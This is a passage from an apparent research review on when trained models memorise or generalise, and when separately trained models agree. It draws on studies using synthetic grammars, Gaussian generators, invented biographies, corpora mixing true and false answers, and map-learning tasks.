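Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) used the grammar with the 4,096-string requirement to study when models learn rules and when they copy, in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained large networks on samples of different sizes, had them generate 1,024 strings at various points in training, and checked whether each string obeyed the rules and whether it copied a training string. With fewer than 4,096 training strings, the models produced legal strings only when they began to copy. With 4,096 or 16,384, fewer than 15% of the generated strings broke a rule before copying began. The model trained on 16,384 strings also used all the rules about equally often, as the grammar requires.

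They then trained two models on separate samples of 1,024 strings from a harder grammar, with 16 symbols, three rules per symbol and five levels. The grammar can produce about $10^{16}$ strings, each 32 letters long. By the formula, a model needs 3,888 strings to learn the first four levels and 11,664 to learn all five. A model trained on 1,024 strings learned the lower levels one after another but never learned the rules of levels 4 and 5. Its errors at those two levels became rare only when it began to copy training strings, which are legal at every level because the grammar produced them.

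The two models agreed closely while they were learning. Favero and colleagues measured the Hellinger distance between the models' predictions on 1,024 new strings. The distance stayed stable until memorisation began, then jumped as each model's predictions shifted towards its own training strings.

The tiny grammar shows how such agreement can arise. Two models that have learned only the lower rules both give y and z a 50% probability each after zzx, so their predictions are identical, and both are wrong by 50 percentage points. If models learn the levels in a fixed order and the sample size determines where they stop, models trained on separate samples of the same size will stop at the same level.

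In the error decomposition, the missing rules count as squared bias, because a model of this kind would lack them whichever 1,024 strings it was trained on. But more data would remove this bias, unlike the bias that leads Othello models to confuse boards with the same legal moves. An experimenter who finds a large shared error on separate samples should therefore repeat the comparison with larger samples before attributing the error to the architecture.

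The study reports no comparison between two models trained on the same 1,024 strings. Such models would presumably have stayed close to each other even after they began to copy those strings. Both models in the study had the same architecture, a convolutional network whose layers match the grammar's tree. A different architecture might stop at a different level of the tree.

### How long memorisation takes

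Comparisons between models trained on separate samples depend heavily on when training stops. A diffusion model can reach the lowest possible training loss only by memorising its training set, so a large enough network will eventually memorise it. Favero and colleagues found that the number of training steps before memorisation starts is proportional to the number of training examples. This held for the grammar, photographs and Wikipedia passages. They fitted the relationship on sets of up to 2,048 photographs and used it to predict when a model trained on 16,384 would start to memorise. The prediction was within 12% of the measured time.

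A calculation for kernel regression, a simpler kind of learner whose training can be analysed exactly, explains the pattern. The model has to fit the sum of a part that reflects the whole distribution and a part that points towards individual training examples. The first part stays much the same as the training set grows, so the time needed to learn it does not change. With $P$ training examples, each accounts for only $1/P$ of the training signal, and the time needed to fit the part around it grows at least in proportion to $P$. Larger training sets therefore leave more time between learning the rules and copying the examples. The number of training steps mattered, not how many times the model revisited each example.

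An experimenter comparing agreement at several sample sizes can't simply stop every model after the same number of steps. Models trained on small samples might already be copying their training data while those trained on large samples are still learning, and their agreement would differ for that reason alone.

### Diverging while still improving

In a newer experiment, *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found that models can start to diverge well before they copy anything. They trained two transformers on separate samples from a grammar with four levels, six symbols and unequal rule probabilities. They then compared the models with each other and with belief propagation to track agreement and accuracy at the same time.

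When each model was trained on 12,000 strings, the two models' predictions first became more alike, then began to diverge while both were still getting closer to the exact predictor. The researchers also built coarser versions of belief propagation that ignore the longest-range patterns. The models began to diverge after they had come closest to the version without the top level of the grammar. They had too few strings to learn that level properly, so each approximated it from the patterns in its own sample. These approximations made both models more accurate but also made them differ. With 5,000 strings, the models fell two levels short of the exact predictor and diverged for longer. With 70,000, they came close to the exact predictor and hardly diverged.

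The error decomposition explains how accuracy and agreement can move in opposite directions. If $b$ is the bias and $V$ the total variance of one model, the average squared error is $b^2+V$, while the average squared difference between two models with separate samples and seeds is $2V$. Suppose $b^2$ falls from 20 to 8 squared percentage points while $V$ rises from 2 to 5. The error falls from 22 to 13, but the squared difference rises from 4 to 10. Someone without the exact predictor might see the larger difference and think the models were getting worse.

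Garnier-Brun and colleagues also tested whether the models had become better at restoring their training strings than new ones. They added noise to a string, had the model remove it, and measured how much of the original came back. At the point in training when the model's generated strings were least biased towards its training set, it restored both kinds equally well. By the time its loss on new strings was lowest, it restored training strings noticeably better. Stopping at the lowest loss, which is common practice, would therefore not have prevented the models from learning quirks of their training sets.

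The same order of events occurred in 15 models trained on sets of 1,024 faces. The generated faces were most alike some time before the loss reached its minimum, and near copies of training pictures made up less than 0.1% of the output throughout.

It is unclear why Favero and colleagues saw the distance between their models stay level until memorisation. They averaged the distance over whole denoising trajectories, which may have hidden a small divergence, while Garnier-Brun and colleagues measured it at the noise level where imperfect predictors differ most from the exact one. The two studies also used different grammars and architectures.

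### Which examples a model memorises first

In the standard Random Hierarchy Model, all strings are equally likely. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) made some rules more common than others at one level of the grammar. The probability of a symbol's $k$th rule was proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With four rules and $\alpha=1$, for example, the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

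Researchers trained models on 20,000 different strings and recorded when each one first appeared among 100,000 generated strings. About 6.4 billion strings were possible, so few of the training strings would have appeared by chance. Strings built from common rules appeared earlier than strings built from rare ones. No string occurred twice in the training set, so repetition of whole strings can't explain this difference. However, common parts recurred in many different strings, and the models began to reproduce these parts before they copied whole strings. A similar test with 10,000 faces, in which "common" faces were defined by attributes such as baldness or lipstick, gave the same result.

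Just before the models began to reproduce whole training strings, they also overused the most common rule and neglected the rare ones. The study did not compare pairs of models, but this error should affect how much they agree. Two models trained on separate strings would copy different strings, yet both might use the common rule 55% of the time when its true share is 48%. They would then share an error that comes neither from the grammar nor from a quirk of one sample. Stopping training when the loss on new strings begins to rise would generally have avoided this phase, though sometimes only by a small margin.

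### Convergence without the hidden factor

In the grammar, separately trained models agreed because they had missed the same rules. Maillard and Goldt (2026) analysed a simpler world in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*. In that world, two models can produce almost the same outputs even though neither has learned the main hidden factor and their estimates of it differ.

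Each example in this world is a list of $d$ random numbers with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The examples have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, a hidden direction $u$ along which the variance is $1+\beta$. In pictures, such a direction might correspond to lighting, which changes many pixels together. The covariance matrix of the source, which records how the numbers vary together, is

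$$\Sigma = I + \beta\,uu^\top.$$

The generator computes an estimate $\hat\Sigma$ of the covariance matrix from $n$ examples, without using a neural network. To produce a new example, it draws a list $z$ of independent random numbers and computes $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$. The experiment requires two such generators, fitted to separate samples and using the same $z$, as in the comparison of faces.

The convergence measure $q$ is the average cosine similarity between the two outputs. The recovery measure $Q$ is the similarity between the directions in which each generator's outputs vary most:

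$$q = \mathbb{E}_z\frac{|\langle \tilde x_0,\tilde x_1\rangle|}{\lVert\tilde x_0\rVert\,\lVert\tilde x_1\rVert}, \qquad Q = |\langle v_0,v_1\rangle|.$$

Here $\tilde x_0$ and $\tilde x_1$ are the outputs, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the directions of greatest variance. Both measures depend on the number of examples per dimension, $\gamma=n/d$. When $d$ is very large, and without any smoothing of the estimated covariance matrix,

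$$q = \big(\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\lambda}\big)^2, \qquad Q = \frac{\beta^2\gamma-1}{\beta(1+\beta\gamma)} \ \text{ if } \gamma\ge\frac{1}{\beta^2}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The values $\lambda$ are the variances of a finite sample along its own main directions when the source has no hidden factor. They spread around 1 according to the Marchenko–Pastur law. As the sample grows, they converge to 1 and $q$ rises smoothly towards 1. The strength of the hidden factor, $\beta$, does not appear in the formula for $q$, because one direction among thousands has almost no effect on the similarity of whole outputs.

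For $\beta=0.5$, recovery can begin only above $1/0.5^2=4$ examples per dimension. The formulas then give these values:

| Examples per dimension | Convergence $q$ | Recovery $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 100 | >0.99 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 examples each, the two generators' outputs have a similarity of 0.94, but their leading directions are unrelated to each other and to $u$. The true variance along $u$ is 1.5, which is less than the largest variance that arises by chance in a sample of this size, $(1+1/\sqrt{4})^2=2.25$. Each generator's leading direction therefore comes from chance variation in its own sample.

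Recovery can also come before convergence. For example, a strong factor with $\beta=4$ becomes detectable at one example per 16 dimensions, when $q$ is only about 0.06. Convergence therefore does not guarantee recovery or depend on it.

Maillard and Goldt relate each measure to a different way of comparing a generator with the true source. High convergence guarantees a small Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension, which averages over all directions. Recovery controls the maximum-sliced distance, which measures the difference along the single direction where the generator and the source differ most. They warn that even the convergence guarantee can fail for data that are not Gaussian. If the true distribution has several separate clusters and both generators miss the same ones, their outputs can be very similar but far from the true distribution, much as in the grammar with two missing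 levels.

They also tested the distinction on real pictures, whose true hidden factors are unknown. At first $Q$ was high even for small samples of CelebA faces, because pictures vary most in broad patterns of light and dark, which a model can estimate from a few examples. To remove this effect, they broke each picture into waves of different frequencies, rescaled the waves to equal strength, and compared the leading pattern of correlation between them. The adjusted measure, $Q^*$, stayed low for small samples and then rose sharply, for both faces and patches of ImageNet pictures.

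A control experiment randomly shifted the waves in each face, which destroys the correlations between waves but preserves their strength. For the simple generator, $q$ and the original $Q$ were just as high as before, while $Q^*$ stayed near zero. So $q$ and $Q$ could not show whether the models had learned anything about how the waves combine to form a face.

They then computed $Q^*$ for diffusion models they trained on separate sets of faces, and for the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. In both cases it rose sharply with the number of training pictures, so the larger generators agreed on a leading pattern as well as on their outputs overall. However, $Q^*$ depends on using waves as the basis, and for real faces it measures only whether two models agree on the pattern. In the Gaussian world, the experimenter can compare each model's leading direction with $u$ directly.

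### Belief states

Some random processes provide an exact target for a model's internal representation as well as for its predictions. A hidden Markov process has an unobserved state, and at each step it emits a token and may move to another state, with fixed probabilities. The two-coin world becomes such a process if the person tossing the coin sometimes swaps it for the other one.

An ideal predictor of this process keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Let $b_i$ be its probability for state $i$, and let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that the process emits token $x$ and moves from state $i$ to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief is

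$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}.$$

Suppose the person swaps the 0.8 coin and the 0.2 coin with probability 0.1 after each toss. After a single 1, the probability that it came from the 0.8 coin is still 80%. The probability that the next toss uses the 0.8 coin is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability of another 1 is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644, slightly lower than the 0.68 for a coin that never changes.

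With three hidden states, a belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point. For some processes, the points reached across all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) tests whether a transformer develops this structure. The researchers trained one on tokens from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. The training data contained only the tokens, so the transformer had to infer the states. The researchers then recorded its residual stream, the activations passed from layer to layer, at every position in every input. They found a plane in the activation space where the points closely resembled the predicted fractal. A closer match was associated with a lower prediction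 loss.

This experiment compares a trained network with the exact answer, not with other trained networks. Extending it to several seeds, architectures and separate samples would be straightforward, and the known belief states would make the representations easier to compare than those of most models. The experimenter could fit a linear map from each network's activations to the triangle, instead of rotating one network's activations to fit another's. For any sequence, the exact belief and two networks' versions of it would then be three points in the same triangle. If both networks' points were off in the same direction, the networks would share an internal error, and the error decomposition could separate the effect of the sample from that of the learner.

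Comparing representations in this way could also reveal differences that don't appear in next-token predictions. In some hidden Markov processes, two beliefs about the hidden state give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. One network might represent these beliefs separately while another merged them, and their next-token predictions would still be identical at that point. For example, Feder and Urbanke's two runs of a two-layer transformer had similar losses but could have represented different beliefs about the hidden symbols.

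## Results from invented biographies and corpora with false answers

A model trained on a grammar can work out strings it has never encountered, because the same rules produce all of them. But many facts, such as where a stranger went to university, can't be worked out from the biographies of other people. To study such facts while knowing the correct answers, researchers write biographies of people who don't exist.

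### A table of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built a generator that several later studies adapt. It invents 100,000 people with unique full names and draws five facts about each one independently: a date of birth, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 subjects and one of 263 employers. Within each list, all values are equally likely. The employer determines a sixth fact, the city where the person works, so everyone who works for Meta Platforms works in Menlo Park. The generator then writes a six-sentence biography of each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence.

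The table of people represents the world, and the biographies are the sample. Models that train on different sentences about the same people can learn all the same facts. If each model instead trains on different people, the models share no facts about individuals, but they can still learn the same list of universities and the same links between employers and cities.

The five independent facts are arbitrary, so a model can learn them only from text about that person. If two models name the right university for someone, both almost certainly learned it from that person's biography, because a guess would be right once in 300 times. The work city can be derived from the employer, so a model that has learned where Meta has its head office can give the work city of any Meta employee, even one it has never encountered, if the question mentions the employer. Two models trained on different people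 can therefore agree on the city because they learned the same rule. They can also agree because they make the same crude guess. Two models that answered "New York" for everyone would always agree but would usually be wrong, since New York is home to only 13.7% of the companies.

Two models that have stored the same facts may still give different answers. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on a single biography per person could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about it, even after further training on questions about other people. Varying the wording and the order of the sentences largely solved this. Adding a second group of 100,000 people, each with five differently worded biographies, also raised accuracy on questions about the original group from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about the original group stayed the same. An experimenter comparing models'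 answers should therefore give each person several varied biographies, because otherwise low agreement may only mean that the models can't retrieve what they have learned.

### Learning individuals and inventing facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked models as they trained on a version of these biographies. Their standard world had 64,000 people, and no fact could be inferred from another. They tested each model's knowledge of a person with sentence templates it had not seen used for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating memorized sentences.

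Without any information about a person, the best prediction gives each value a probability equal to its overall frequency. If 200 universities are equally common, each gets a probability of 1/200, and the loss is $\log_2 200 \approx 7.64$ bits. Zucchet and colleagues call the average of this loss over all attributes the no-knowledge baseline.

The models quickly learned the overall frequencies, which brought their loss down to this baseline. The loss then stalled for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to learn which facts belonged to whom only after this stall. During it, they developed the attention patterns needed to look up a fact from a name. (Attention is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens.) When the researchers gave a new network the attention patterns of one already past the stall, the stall disappeared. The same sequence occurred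 with larger models and with a different architecture, and varied little across five seeds.

The study compared models with the baseline and not with each other, but their agreement can be predicted from the baseline. While they are stalled, two models should make nearly identical predictions about everyone, although neither has learned anything about any individual. High agreement at that stage would show only that they had learned the same frequencies.

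Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who did not appear in the training data. For these people, the overall frequencies remain the best prediction however long training continues. But soon after the stall ended, the models' loss on them rose above the baseline, because the models had begun to give high probabilities to particular wrong answers. For example, a model that puts 50% on one university picked at random, and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199, has an average loss of about 8.6 bits, about one bit more than if it gave all 200 equal probability. The models were less confident about these people than about people they had trained on, so a researcher could detect some of the invented answers.

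The models began inventing answers at the same time as they acquired knowledge, and the researchers suggest that the two may be counterparts. They leave open which people in the training data influence a model's guess about someone not in that data. This matters for agreement because two models that draw on the same people may well make the same guess.

### Testing whether two models invent the same answer

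No published experiment seems to compare the answers that separately trained models invent about the same unseen people. An experimenter could easily run one by training models on biographies in which 300 universities are equally common, then asking each model which university each of 10,000 people attended, using people who appear in none of the models' training data. If two models guess independently and evenly among the universities, they will give the same answer for about 33 people, with a standard deviation of about six. Sixty matches would be very hard to explain by chance.

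Two models could still match often just because both favour certain universities for everyone. If each names the same university for 20% of people and spreads its other answers evenly, they will match on about 4.2% of people, even if neither model's answers depend on the names. The table can create such favourites. With 100,000 people and 300 universities, the average university has 333 graduates, but the most common one will typically have about 385. A model that must give its most likely answer might name that university for every person not in the table, and so might any other model trained on the same table. To correct for this, the experimenter can shuffle one model's answers among the people and count the matches again. Only the excess over the shuffled count depends on who the person is.

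That excess would most likely come from similar names. A model asked about Anya Rose Forger, who isn't in its training data, might name the university of Anya Briar Forger, who is. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), a paper on detecting invented answers, describes suitable test questions about people the model had never encountered, created by changing the middle names of 2,000 people from the training data. If two models both give such a person the original's university, they have made the same mix-up, and the experimenter can trace it to a particular biography.

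Comparing models trained on biographies of the same people with models trained on biographies of different people would separate the effect of the biographies from a learner bias, such as a tendency of the architecture to associate certain names with certain answers. All the models should train from scratch. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they trained a finished model further on new people, it lost much of its knowledge of the old ones within a few hundred steps, so adding different people to copies of one model would also change what the copies know about the original people.

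Researchers could ask existing language models similar questions. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) uses questions about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 kinds of fact, with the names checked against Wikipedia and Wikidata to avoid real ones. Comparing several models' answers would show how often the models invent the same answer. It would not show why, because the models have trained on much of the same text.

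### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical reason to expect errors about arbitrary facts even when all the training text is true. In their model, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, so the answer to one question reveals nothing about another. The training data consist of $N$ examples, each with either the correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, $s$, is the number of questions that receive an answer exactly once in the data, divided by $N$. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%, the trained model's error rate satisfies

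$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

Here $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability the model gives to the responses it rates above a threshold with how often those responses really occur.

Suppose the facts are birthdays, each with 364 wrong answers, and 20% of the examples are singletons. With 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With one million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8% because the third term is larger.

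The proof builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. A calibrated model has to allow for these missing facts, but it can only guess what they are. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors but is badly calibrated as a predictor of its training text. The theorem therefore applies to models trained only to match their text, and doesn't show that errors are inevitable for models trained further to answer "I don't know" when they lack a fact.

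The theorem sets a minimum error rate but doesn't determine which wrong answers a model gives. Two models trained on the same text lack the same facts, so they will tend to fail on the same questions. Zucchet and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their models were slowest to learn about the people who appeared least often. But models that fail on the same question may still give different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year. This is only one question, but in a world of invented biographies an experimenter could measure both how often two models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer.

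### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

Unlike ordinary training text, the biographies contain no false statements. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours the right answer when a corpus gives a right and a wrong one equally often. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

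In one corpus the errors were random, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$. A new corpus generated the same way would contain different errors, so these are sampling quirks. In another corpus the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. These errors amount to a selection effect, because every corpus generated that way would contain the same false answers.

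Krestnikov scored each model by the share of probability that it gave to the right answer:

$$\text{share} = \frac{R}{R + W_1 + \cdots + W_k}.$$

Here $R$ is the probability of the right answer, and $W_1$ to $W_k$ are the probabilities of the wrong solutions the program could have written for that problem. On average, $k$ is 12 for the random errors, and it is 1 for the false rule. Since the corpus contains one right and one wrong solution to each problem, a model that only reproduces these frequencies scores exactly 50%, whatever the value of $k$.

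The more usual test compares the right answer with a single wrong answer, which can be very misleading. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot predict which of 12 errors will appear. It assigns a probability of 50% to the right answer and about 4% to each wrong one. The right answer then scores higher in every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

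| Parameters | Random errors, pairwise wins | Random errors, share | False rule, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the right answer is 37 points above chance on the pairwise test but only nine points above chance when measured by the share. At the smaller sizes, the pairwise test still shows a strong preference for the truth, while the share shows none.

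The smaller models probably have very low shares because they give some probability to wrong solutions they have never encountered, not because they prefer errors. Krestnikov measured this effect on a related set of arithmetic problems by training models on correct solutions only. The right answer should then get 100%, but it got 99.7% from the largest model and only 64.1% from the smallest. The effect could therefore hide a small preference for the truth in the smaller models.

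The false rule's results fall slightly below 50% because its wrong solutions are a little shorter than the right ones, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities. Among problems whose solutions have equal lengths, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. In a second corpus, where each problem appeared with only one solution, either right or wrong, the largest models scored 59.4% against random errors and 50.1% against a false rule.

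The exact predictor assigns the right answer a probability of 50% in both corpora. In the error decomposition, the 59.0% result therefore shows a learner bias of nine points, which is unusual because it favours the truth. With the false rule, the models showed no such bias, so they reproduced the selection effect almost exactly.

### Compression and predictability

Krestnikov had expected compression to explain models' preference for the truth. A model that predicts its data well can also be used to store that data in little space, and true mathematics may take less space than a list of unrelated errors. On this account, a model should prefer the truth more strongly when the false system is more complicated, but two experiments designed to show this effect did not find it.

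In the first experiment, each wrong answer came from one of several false rules, picked at random for each problem. Moving from one false rule to two raised the right answer's pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the false probability between two answers, making each easier to beat, so the rise in wins was weaker support for the theory than it first seemed. With ten false rules, the right answer won 90% of comparisons, although its share fell to 38.7%.

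The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a fixed table to the product of two numbers. A longer table takes more space to store, so the share should have risen with the table's length. It rose from 55.6% for a table with one entry to 71.8% for a table with 64 (both at 86 million parameters) when measured against the one wrong answer in the corpus. But it fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every answer the table could have produced. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread the probability they gave to false answers over many entries.

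The table with one entry is an exception to the main finding. It is a consistent false rule with only one wrong answer per problem, yet the right answer's share was above 50% at every model size and reached 62.6% in the smallest models. It may matter that the rule changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation. So it would be too strong to say that training never favours the truth over a consistent falsehood.

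How well a model can predict the error seems to matter more than how much space the error takes. In a further experiment, the wrong answer came from a table of ten numbers, and a digit in the problem determined which entry to use. Krestnikov varied how hard this choice was to learn and scored all the models on new problems, against the same set of about 17 possible errors. These are the results for models with 474 million parameters:

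| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Share of the right answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a function of all the numbers, which no model learned | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The contrast persisted in models with 3.08 billion parameters, which scored 56.6% when the choice was random and 43.7% when it depended on one digit. (The function of all the numbers chose from the full set of errors instead of the table of ten, so that row is less comparable with the others.)

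The models still gave the right answer more probability than the particular wrong answer that the rule selected, by about 65 to 35, so a share of 43.4% doesn't prove that they preferred the false system. They also gave probability to the other possible errors, perhaps because they were less sure of the arithmetic, and this brought the share below 50%. The corpora contained different problems, so the models may also have differed in how well they learned to calculate.

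Krestnikov tried a similar test on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia, mixing original and altered paragraphs in equal numbers. When the alterations were consistent, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", models favoured the original in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, again showing no preference for the truth. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but that result can't be interpreted, because a paragraph has so many possible false versions that a model without any preference would favour the original in almost every comparison. By restricting the test to paragraphs with a single name, Krestnikov could list the false versions, about 2,800 for each paragraph. But even a model trained on unaltered text gave the right version only 5.6% of the probability, so that share was not a useful measure there. Exact scoring of this kind requires a small world in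 which the experimenter can list every error.

### From preferences to shared falsehoods

Krestnikov trained four models with different seeds for each main condition, and their scores were very similar. Against random errors, the four largest models all had shares between about 58% and 60%. But these scores are averages over thousands of problems, and Krestnikov does not report whether models with different seeds favoured the same false answers.

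The same averages can occur with very different amounts of agreement. Suppose two models trained with the false rule each give the false answer an average probability of 50%. They might split their probability evenly between the right and false answers on every problem. Or each might be nearly certain of the right answer on half the problems and of the false answer on the other half. In that case, they would agree on the false answer for about half of all problems if they favored it on the same half, but almost never if they favored it on opposite halves.

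When the falsehood is in the majority, however, the averages are enough to guarantee agreement. Krestnikov also trained the smallest models on corpora in which 80% of the solutions followed the false rule. They rated the false answer above the right one on 90.4% of problems. If two models both do this on 90.4% of the same problems, there must be at least 80.8% on which they do it together, and there is only one false answer to choose. With 60% false solutions, the models favoured the false answer on 72.2% of problems, so two of them must do so together on at least 44.4%. (The pairwise test is fair here, since a single false answer leaves nothing to divide.)

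A rough calculation shows how much consistency could matter in corpora with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. It assumes that every problem has the largest models' average answer probabilities, and that two models choose their answers independently according to those probabilities. With the false rule, each model gives the false answer 51% of the time, so both give it 26% of the time. This holds whether or not they trained on the same corpus, because the rule is the same in every corpus.

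With random errors, the scores imply about 59% for the right answer, 17% for the particular error in the corpus and 24% for the other 11 possible errors together. Two models would then give the same wrong answer about 3.4% of the time if they were trained on the same corpus, and about 1.2% of the time if their corpora contained different errors. Compared with random errors in a shared corpus, the false rule raises one model's error rate only from 41% to 51%, but makes the same wrong answer from both models nearly eight times as common. These figures are calculated from the scores rather than measured, and the true ones depend on how much the models are unsure about the same problems. Comparing their answers problem by problem could show this.

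If the calculation is roughly right, a vote among many models should work well against random errors, because the wrong votes scatter. Another of Krestnikov's results supports this. When the corpus contained four random errors for every right answer to a problem, the largest models still answered correctly 36.1% of the time, well above the 20% expected from frequencies alone. The right answer could therefore easily be the most common one. A vote would offer little protection against a consistent false rule.

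### Conflicting facts in different styles

In Krestnikov's corpora, the right and wrong solutions looked alike. On the web, reliable and unreliable statements often differ in style, and a model might use that difference to choose between them. Li, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Formality is Favored* (2024) with two conflicting sets of facts about each of 1,000 invented people. They wrote five texts for each set, using the style of a newspaper for one and a novel for the other, for example. Then they trained an existing model, LLaMA-2-7B, on both sets and measured how often it gave the newspaper's version the higher probability. A model without a preference would score 50%, because both versions appeared equally often.

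The model favoured newspapers over novels for 63.9% of facts and over social media for 60.7%. It favoured scientific reports about as strongly, and correct spelling over poor spelling for 59.5%. The newspaper version kept its advantage even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching their style. Neither version was true, so these preferences must come from the model's earlier training or from the styles themselves, rather than from knowledge of the people.

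The researchers propose that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of their data. To test this, they attached invented newspaper names to the biographies. For one group of people, the facts from one set of newspapers matched most of the other texts. The model then favoured those newspapers for a second group of people, for whom it had no such supporting texts. It also learned which texts to favour when the only clue was whether an issue number was above or below 1,000. The model's original preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when both had equal support from other texts, and reversed when novels had nine times as much support.

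Separately trained models may therefore also accept the same error because it appears in a formal style, if they have all learned from web text that formal writing is usually consistent with other writing. Three other models shared the preference for newspapers over social media. Pythia scored 77.3%, and two models tested in Chinese scored 57.2% and 60.1%. But a shared preference of this size would not produce much agreement alone. If LLaMA-2 and Pythia had nothing else in common, they would choose the same version of a fact about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for models without a preference. The researchers compared average scores, so the actual rate of agreement is unknown.

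### Tracing a conflict inside a model

A model that has learned two versions of a fact may give only one. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) looked for the other version inside four language models. They trained each model further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography with a different university or employer. They also trained a copy of each model without the conflicting biographies.

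They then estimated what each model would have predicted if it had stopped at an earlier layer. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain through the middle layers. Over roughly the last eight layers, certainty kept rising in the copy without conflicts but fell in the copy with conflicts as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

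Pham and colleagues could often make a model switch to the other version. They did this by amplifying the 30 attention heads (small units that carry information from one token to another) that contributed most to that version. This worked for 84% to 99% of conflicts about invented people, depending on the model, but for only 48% to 78% of conflicts about real subjects, which had appeared in the models' original training. The researchers then looked for a common set of heads that settled conflicts in general. Acting on the heads that recurred in at least half of the conflicts about invented people changed only 5% to 52% of the answers. They think it more likely that separate sets of heads retrieve the two versions and that the stronger signal determines the answer.

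If so, two models that give the same answer may both have also stored the alternative, and a slightly different question might make one of them switch. An experimenter can detect this by comparing the probabilities each model gives to both versions, as well as the final answers. Pham and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell from their results whether a second run with a new seed would favour the same version for the same people.

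## Results from models given different tasks in one world

Two models trained on the same biographies share their training text as well as the facts behind it. An experimenter can remove the overlap in text by training each model on a different kind of question about the same world. Suppose one model learns only the distances between cities, and another learns only the compass directions between them. If the two models still arrange the cities in a similar way internally, shared examples can't be the reason, because they had none, although a shared architecture could be.

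This design also tests the multitask mechanism that Huh and colleagues proposed for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If that mechanism is correct, models trained on more tasks should end up more alike.

### A map learned from questions

On Park's flat map, a random code stands for each of the 5,075 cities and gives no hint of its location. For example, the line "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. The seven tasks constrain the map to different extents:

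| Task | Question | Changes to the map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Moving, turning or mirroring it |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline through several cities? | Moving, turning or mirroring it |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | The same, or rescaling it |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Moving or rescaling it |
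| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Moving, turning or mirroring it, or stretching it one way and squeezing it equally the other way |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the area enclosed by several others? | Moving, turning, mirroring, rescaling or stretching it |
| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? | Moving, turning, mirroring, rescaling or stretching it |

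Park trained small six-layer transformers on different sets of tasks, with three seeds for the main comparisons. Park measured similarity by applying centred kernel alignment (CKA) to the models' activations for each city's code.

A linear probe could read the cities' coordinates almost perfectly from every kind of single-task model except the crossing models, which failed to learn their task. But the distance models arranged the cities in threads, the angle models spread them over a sheet, and the compass models grouped them into separate clusters. In the fifth layer, CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Even models trained on the same task varied considerably between seeds.

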